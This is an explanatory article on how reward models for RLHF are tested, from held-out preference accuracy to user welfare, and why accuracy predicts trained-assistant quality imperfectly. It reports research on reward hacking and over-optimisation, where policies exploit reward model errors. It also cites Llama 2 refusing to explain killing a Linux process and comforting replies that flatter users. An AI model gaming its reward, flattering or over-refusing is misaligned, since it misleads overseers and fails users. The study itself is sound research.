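# Held-out preference agreement and user welfare as tests of a reward model

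## Reward models, held-out comparisons and user welfare

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI assistant's response. Developers fit it to human choices between responses, then use its scores to train the assistant or to choose among the assistant's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF is one stage of the training that turns a raw language model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that answers questions.

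Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. A high rate is evidence that the model has learned what raters tend to choose. That is several steps removed from showing that the people who later use the assistant end up better off.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a rater preferred. In the usual procedure, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a rater reads the prompt and both responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. An early one at the AI company Anthropic had eight, so raters could not mark a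 tie. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep its direction, so that one response becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected". A chosen response can still be wrong. If both answers to a medical question contain errors, the rater can pick the less bad one, and the pair enters the dataset like any other.

The raters may be contractors, experts or members of the public. Lambert estimates that a small contract with weekly deliveries over about six weeks costs roughly 500,000 dollars. The website Chatbot Arena gets its labels from visitors, who type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 pairs from the site, labelled by 6,120 people. These raters are also the users, but their votes still record immediate judgements about two texts.

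To turn choices into scores, developers generally start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It treats each response as having a hidden strength, and each choice as a noisy reflection of the two strengths. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

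Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 for A. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, and the next adjustment widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and the adjustment narrows the gap, more than twice as strongly. The finished reward model results from many such adjustments over the whole dataset.

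The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on score differences and adds that the zero point of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt. If one response to a prompt scores 1.2 and another scores 0.4, raters are predicted to choose the first about 69 times in 100, but the first may not be good or even acceptable. The prediction is an extrapolation when the responses are unlike any that the raters compared.

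### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

Before training starts, developers set some of the pairs aside. Held-out accuracy is the share of these on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing would give 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a correctly ordered pair counts as a success whether the gap is 3 or 0.01. The details vary by test. Frick and colleagues leave out votes that ended in a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

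Perfect agreement with held-out comparisons is not a sensible target, because raters disagree with each other. Suppose seven in ten raters prefer response A to response B. The reward model gives each response a fixed score, so it always ranks the same one higher. If it ranks A higher, it matches a randomly picked rater 70% of the time, and a larger model or dataset cannot improve on that.

Real disagreement is about this large. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons,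 which suggests that much of the disagreement came from things that one reader noticed and another missed. Written criteria may also help. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has 1,331 pairs on legal questions, with rubrics to guide the labelling, and a double-blind check on 5% of them found agreement of around 80%.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate at which annotators agree as the ceiling on held-out performance, which it need not be. Three experts labelled each of the paper's 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The best scoring method reached 65.68% on held-out pairs, and Lv and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous cases.

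The arithmetic casts doubt on that conclusion. On the seven-in-ten pair above, two random raters agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), yet a reward model can match a single rater 70% of the time by always choosing A. If the test label is a majority vote of three raters, the model can match it 78% of the time, because a majority favours A more reliably than one person does. Lv and colleagues used majority-vote labels of this kind. If their experts voted independently, an agreement rate of 71.4% is consistent with a ceiling of 71% (unanimity on some pairs, coin-flips on the rest), about 92% (the same degree of disagreement on every pair), or anything in between, so their method may be close to its ceiling or far below it.

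The label also depends on whom the developers hired. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair of responses. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha attributes this to a difference between kinds of rater and considers it a low estimate, since unanimous items are easier to judge. With only two people in each group, however, chance alone produces some reversals. If 70% of a pool of raters prefer one response, two unanimous groups of two drawn from that pool would contradict each other about a quarter of the time. It is therefore unclear how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise. In either case, a reward model marked wrong on such an item may agree with other raters.

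### How the score shapes the assistant

Developers use the score in two main ways. In both, the language model that writes the responses is called the "policy". The simpler way, best-of-N, does not change the policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first.

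In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy can produce responses unlike any that raters compared, where the scores are least trustworthy. Over-optimisation means pushing the score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Lambert reproduces a 2022 Anthropic experiment that shows this. The researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

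The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training maximises, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,[\ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. (The average of the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) Say the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response. The bracket is then ln 20, about 3. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 1.2 counts as 0.9. A larger $\lambda$ holds the policy closer to its origin and slows its progress. Lambert doubts that any setting removes the problem altogether,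 since the score is only a learned stand-in for what developers want.

### User welfare and its measures

User welfare is how well a user's life or task goes as a result of using the assistant, judged by what happens after the conversation. It is hard to show that the assistant caused an outcome. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Separating these explanations usually takes an experiment that randomly assigns people to an assistant or to a version of it.

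In *Position*, a paper in favour of assistants built for long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition: how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes in the longer term, rather than their mood in the moment. They mean effects over days, weeks or longer, such as less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

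Researchers can capture some of this with validated questionnaires, which earlier studies have checked for consistency and against other evidence. Anderson and colleagues recommend the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with five statements about their lives, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Comparable scales exist for mood and for loneliness, with questions such as how often a person feels left out. These questionnaires are most informative when the same people answer them before and after some weeks of use.

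When a user came with a task, a study can check whether it succeeded, such as whether the program ran or the student passed an exam taken without the assistant. Task success is easier to verify than a feeling, but it doesn't measure anything outside the task. When a user wanted advice on a decision, researchers can ask later whether the user regrets the decision, though people may regret a sound decision because it turned out badly.

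Companies also count return visits, which are easy to record but contested as a measure of user welfare. People return to a tool because it helps them, but also out of habit or dependence, and someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. Anderson and colleagues object to retention as a target because it rewards continued use even when less use would serve the person better.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well, and this disagreement underlies the choice of welfare measure. Some theories identify welfare with pleasure and the absence of suffering, and mood scales best fit these theories. Others identify it with the satisfaction of a person's preferences, often only those the person would have if well informed. Later regret is a rough guide to these informed preferences. A third group holds that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement,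 are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The theories agree about most cases but disagree about some, such as an assistant that keeps a user contented and ignorant. Which theory should guide training is disputed.

Even if the preference theory of welfare is true, a reward model that accurately predicts raters' choices does not necessarily predict user welfare. A rater's choice between two responses is a preference, but the rater often knows little about the user's situation, and a preference for one text over another is not a preference about how one's life turns out.

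### From accuracy to welfare

An argument from held-out accuracy to welfare has to pass through four links:

1. Accuracy: the reward model scores the responses that raters preferred above the ones they rejected, on pairs it has not seen.
2. The trained policy: an assistant trained or steered by that reward model gives better responses than it otherwise would.
3. Live reactions: real users respond better to that assistant, for instance with more thumbs-up or higher ratings.
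4. Later welfare: those users are better off some weeks on.

A reward model can agree with held-out preferences and still favour replies that don't serve the user's welfare. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting reply, and a reward model trained on single turns would favour it. The user may well be grateful each time, but over several weeks the same reply can put off an honest look at the situation. Labels on single responses would not capture that harm. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF for text, already warned against evaluating a model with the same group of people who had trained it. A good result would show that the model fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements "capture what we really care about".

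Developers nonetheless rely on accuracy for practical reasons. Once they have paid for a set of labelled pairs, they can test any number of reward models on it without hiring anyone again, and the same model gets the same result each time. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models on one set of 1,865 prompts. To judge a reward model by the assistant it produces, developers must first train the assistant, which Frick and colleagues call prohibitively expensive and slow to do for every candidate. To measure live reactions, developers need a product with users. To measure welfare, they also need those users to agree to follow-up and answer weeks later. Many users will not, and the developers may have replaced the model by the time the others answer.

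## Why equally accurate reward models can train different assistants

Held-out accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning do not. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore produce very different assistants.

### Ten responses, two reward models

Suppose a policy has written ten responses to a prompt, with true quality ranging from 10 points for the best to 1 for the worst. Reward model A gives its highest score to the worst response and orders the other nine correctly. Of the 45 possible pairs, it gets the nine that contain the worst response wrong and the other 36 right, an accuracy of 80%. Reward model B ranks the best response first but reverses the order of the responses truly ranked 2 to 5 and of those ranked 7 to 9. It gets six pairs wrong in the first group and three in the second, so its accuracy is also 80%.

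With best-of-10, the user sees the worst response under model A and the best one under model B. The table gives the average true quality of the response the user sees for N = 10 and for smaller N, assuming the N responses are drawn at random from the ten.

| N | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.33 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 7.70 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 8.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

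Model A helps a little when N is small, because a small draw usually misses the worst response. At N = 5 it does worse than a random pick, because half of all draws contain that response. This is a small example of over-optimisation, in which the score of the chosen response keeps rising with N while its true quality peaks and then falls sharply.

The two models already differ at N = 2, where the user gets the winner of a single pair, because Model A's mistakes reduce user welfare more. Accuracy counts preferring the worst response to the best as one error, the same as preferring the third-best to the second-best.

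### Errors at the top of the ranking

The example generalises. Imagine lining up all the responses a policy might write to a prompt, from the lowest score to the highest. Let $u$ be a response's position in the line, so that $u = 0.99$ means it outscores 99% of the others, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that position. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard formula for the average true quality under best-of-N:

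$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

A response at position $u$ wins if the other $N-1$ draws all fall below it, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, so the density of the winner's position is $N u^{N-1}$. As $N$ grows, the winner is more likely to be near $u = 1$. At $N = 64$, it lies above the 99th percentile about half the time. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores would then affect about half the responses users see, although only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs contain such a response.

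The items that rank highest on any imperfect score will, on average, be worse than their scores suggest, because of regression to the mean. Students with the highest marks on one exam, for example, tend to do less well on the next because some of them were lucky the first time. When someone optimises a measure, this effect is called the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

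To derive it, let $X$ be a response's true quality and $Z$ the reward model's error, so that the score is $S = X + Z$. Assume that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and call their variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. The aim is to find the average true quality of responses that score $s$. Split the true quality into a multiple of the score and a remainder, $X = kS + W$, and choose $k$ so that the remainder $W$ is uncorrelated with the score. The covariance of $X$ and $S$ is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of $S$ is $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. The covariance of $W$ and $S$ is therefore $\sigma^2 - k(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, which is zero when

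$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so $W$ averages zero at every score. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\, s$$

If the errors vary as much as true quality does, $k$ is one half. Responses that score 3 points above the mean are then only 1.5 points better on average, and the other 1.5 points come from error.

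Under these assumptions, the reward model orders a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\sqrt{k})/\pi$ of pairs correctly, or 75% when $k$ is one half. Accuracy therefore determines $k$, so two equally accurate reward models would do equally well under best-of-N. True quality would never fall, since $k$ is always positive. If errors were independent, normally distributed noise, held-out accuracy would be all a developer needed to know about a reward model for best-of-N. Model A is a problem because its errors do not meet those conditions.

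Real reward models have errors of the more troublesome sort too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters play the part of the human raters and counted its "gold" score as the truth. They fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to its choices, and then optimised a policy against each one. The gold score first rose and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

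$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 6 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more optimisation before the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

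One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the reward model's favourite answer was "A sponge". With N = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The reward model's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. (At N = 30,000 the favourite was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.)

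Since normally distributed noise cannot make true quality fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which learned patterns fail on responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

Unusual noise in the reward model can also make true quality decline as N grows. Gui and colleagues analyse errors that are independent of true quality when true quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, best-of-N approaches the best possible quality as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are fairly common, quality eventually falls to that of a random response, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a large error than from high quality. Quality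 can fall below random if the errors are largest on bad responses. In one simulation of that kind, true quality declined as N grew even though the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues checked how often this happens with 13 reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using responses that Frick and colleagues had released. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average. Using the reward model Starling-7B to choose the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. But plain ranking accuracy was almost as good at identifying the cases where a limit on N would help as a statistic designed to measure only the top-scoring responses (0.972 against 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Reward models like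 model A are possible, but in these data the ones that failed at the top were mostly inaccurate overall.

Gao and colleagues also found weak support for their guess that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of model size and data. This favours held-out tests, but the reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same source of labels, so they may have made similar mistakes.

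The amount of preference data also limits how far a developer can push. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Letting $K$ grow much beyond $\ln M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, though one with $\ln M$ in place of its square root did nearly as well. Either way, returns diminish steeply: 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%.

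### The size of score differences

Best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also uses how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

One way to test the gaps is to check whether the reward model is calibrated, meaning that raters choose a response about 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy, which suggests that the gaps hold some information that accuracy doesn't capture. The study leaves the effect on training to later work.

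Razin and colleagues study a different property, which they call reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. Reward variance is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

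Consider five possible responses, from V (the best) to Z (the worst). The policy writes W, X and Y about a third of the time each, and V and Z almost never. One reward model spreads its scores out, and another bunches the middle three together:

| Response | Policy's probability | Spread-out scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| W | about 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| X | about 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
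| Y | about 1/3 | −0.8 | −0.02 |
| Z | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both sets of scores are perfectly accurate and span the same range, but the reward variance is about 0.43 for the spread-out scores and 0.0003 for the bunched ones.

This matters because policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust a policy according to how far each response's score is from the average. In the simplest case, the push on each response is its probability times that gap, $\pi(y \mid x)\,(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))$. For response W, the push is about 0.27 with the spread-out scores and 0.007 with the bunched ones. V scores far above average under both, but the policy almost never produces it, so its push is also close to zero. Training on the bunched scores therefore barely changes the policy.

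A weak push at the start wouldn't matter much if it soon grew stronger. Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly, because low reward variance shrinks the higher derivatives of the training objective along with the first. They conclude that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\right)^{-1/3}$$

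This holds whether one measures progress by the reward model's own score or by true reward. The two variances in the example differ by a factor of 1,600, so, other things being equal, the minimum time is about twelve times as long with the bunched scores.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises their variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies noise. Developers estimate the push from a sample of responses, and when the variance is low, these estimates are mostly noise. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the scores by a constant in preliminary experiments and saw the same pattern as before. *ReDit* (2025) describes another approach for accurate rewards that take only a few distinct values. Adding random noise to these rewards raised their variance and sped up training.

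Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it. A reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly can improve the policy quickly if it scores one excellent response much higher than everything else. They argue that speed can vary at almost any level of accuracy, not that accurate reward models train policies badly. They also note that less accurate reward models are usually more prone to over-optimisation as training continues.

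*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends the analysis to individual mistakes. Errors hardly matter on responses that the reward model scores low or that the policy almost never produces. But the policy may shift probability toward a mediocre response and stay there for a long time. Scoring such a response too low can therefore speed up learning, even though a held-out test would count the misordered pairs against the reward model.

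These proofs assume that the developer can compute the push exactly and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. The results comparing fast and slow reward models also assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response, so learning about one response doesn't affect similar ones, as it would in a real language model. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but it includes a term for how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and in principle that term could grow during training and offset low variance. Although the bound guarantees slow progress when variance is low, it doesn't show that high variance makes progress fast. The comparisons prove only that certain reward models exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether developers are likely to encounter them.

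### Test responses from other models

Accuracy also depends on where the test responses come from. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only on-policy responses, which are those generated by the policy being trained. Public benchmarks have to serve developers with many different policies, so they mostly contain off-policy responses, which come from other sources, such as other language models.

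Razin and colleagues examined this difference together with reward variance, using a small open language model called Pythia-2.8B. A public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the truth. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself. The other responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following:

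| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest off-policy accuracy but the lowest on-policy accuracy. The model trained only on the policy's own responses had the highest on-policy accuracy, but a developer who tested the five on UltraFeedback alone would have ranked it last. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

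They then trained the policy with each reward model for six passes over the prompts. The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, an imperfect reward model even raised true reward more than ArmoRM itself did, although true reward was defined as ArmoRM's score. The advantage didn't last, because with enough training on an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

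The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of variance and accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so either could explain why some produced better assistants than others. Only the squeezed version and ArmoRM itself separate the two, and the squeezed version is artificial. After one pass, a simple average of variance and accuracy tracked the gain in true reward more closely than either did alone.

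A reward model can train one policy well and another poorly because reward variance depends on what the policy writes. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both excellent, but a reward model gives a high score to the first and the same low score to everything else. A policy that already writes the first response occasionally will learn quickly, but one that never writes it gets the same low score every time and learns almost nothing, even if it sometimes writes the other excellent response.

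Razin and colleagues found signs of this with real models. They used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that raised true reward the most differed from policy to policy, and it was not always the most accurate one. Accuracy still mattered. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest in true reward.

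Even an on-policy test goes out of date, because training changes the policy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that reward models that perform alike on their training distribution can score responses very differently once the policy has moved away from that distribution. A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses and refit the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a training run of total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true reward, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. The regressional loss remains, because new labels of the same kind are just as noisy.

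In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the general problem "objective mismatch". The term comes from an area of robotics and control in which a system learns to predict its environment and then uses the predictions to choose actions. Engineers train the predictor to be accurate, but the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions. Lambert and Calandra argue that a mismatch can arise in more places in RLHF, because developers train the reward model to agree with raters, train the policy to get a high score, and judge the finished assistant by other tests. Developers commonly assume that a rising score means the assistant is improving. Lambert and Calandra suggest that one symptom was a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently confusing a running program with a living creature.

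## How well held-out accuracy predicts the trained assistant's scores

To test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's scores, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models on the same comparisons. They then use each reward model to train or steer a copy of the same policy, score the resulting policies, and calculate how closely those scores correlate with the reward models' accuracy.

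Pearson's correlation, the most common measure, is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of reward model pairs that have the same order by accuracy and by outcome, minus the share that have opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means that the more accurate reward model gives the better policy in three out of four pairs.

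Published correlations between held-out accuracy and the trained assistant's scores range from below zero to 0.87. An early paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones. It covered one question-answering dataset and used reward models based on Longformer, a small language model from 2020. Later experiments with larger models have mostly found a positive relationship, no relationship, or inconclusive results.

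### Simulated raters

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, let a reward model stand in for the truth, as Gao and colleagues had done. They fitted ten reward models to the same preference data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels each time. Each of the ten then served in turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect imitations of it, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised an open model from Meta, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with best-of-N and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their measure of success was

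$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average true score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against an imitation, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised in the same way against the truth. If the starting policy averages 2 points, the truth raises it to 6 and the imitation raises it to 5, the ratio is 0.75.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public test, correlated with this ratio at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO (Pearson). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh, because the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO (Kendall's tau of 0.66 and 0.47). Accuracy was less dependable for identifying the best of the nine imitations. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate imitation had an average reciprocal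 rank of 0.52, on a scale where first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 1/3. Choosing an imitation at random would give 0.31.

Real reward models are probably harder to predict than these ten, which differed only in their share of randomly reversed labels, whereas real ones also differ in architecture, training data and the shortcuts they have learned. Even among the ten, over-optimisation varied at similar levels of accuracy. When the reward model with no reversed labels served as the truth, true scores hardly fell as best-of-N optimisation increased, but they fell under nearly every imitation when the truth was the model with 15% reversed labels.

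Wen and colleagues also looked for a better test. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-N and to 0.67 under PPO. The best alternative statistic on the same five responses reached 0.68 under best-of-N and 0.69 under PPO. These gains are no larger than the variation between repeated samples of test responses. With a fixed budget of human comparisons, extra responses still helped somewhat under best-of-N but made little difference under PPO. A measure of calibration error had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06.

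Testing on the policy's own responses did not reliably help either. Compared with testing on the original RewardBench responses, it raised the Spearman correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N. Razin and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on other models' responses could be badly misleading, probably because their reward models had learned from different sources of responses. Wen and colleagues instead randomly reversed labels, which should lower accuracy on every kind of response, so the source of the test responses mattered less.

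### From best-of-N to reinforcement learning

The highest correlation comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested 113 reward models using best-of-16 selection on responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not had preference training. They measured success by the selected responses' average score on seven public tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. This average had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2. They deliberately chose a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts that the choice of response made little difference.

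The relationship looked quite different in the PPO experiments, which used 17 reward models. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine public tests before PPO training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
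| Mismatched | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine ordinary matched reward models differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the average scores of the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The correlation between the two is slightly negative, at about −0.26. The policies' scores may level off partly because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy across several training settings, which would hide a decline later in training.

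Three of the mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family. The other two were trained only on a dataset whose prompts differed from those in the PPO training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, belongs to this group. It gave the best result of the 17 under best-of-N but the third-worst under PPO, where it left the policy at 54.5, barely above its starting point. Malik and colleagues do not establish why the mismatch hurts PPO results so much. One possible cause is low reward variance, which depends on what the policy writes. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, because the finished reward model may not suit another policy.

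Frick and colleagues used a method between best-of-N and full reinforcement learning. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on the original RewardBench and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the response each reward model scored highest as chosen and one at a randomly drawn rank as rejected. They trained nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's labels, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. DPO doesn't use the reward model after the pairs are labelled. They then put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

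Reward models' accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes had a correlation of about 0.77 with the trained policies' standing on the site, higher than any other statistic tried on those votes. The correlation rose to 0.80 when each reward model was judged by its weaker categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. A reward model's ability to put 20 well-known language models in the right overall order had almost no correlation with the policies' standing, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it.

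The conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the test and the outcome were both votes by visitors to the same website, and most of the training prompts came from there too. The policies were also trained with DPO, so they could not search for new responses that the reward model would overrate. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

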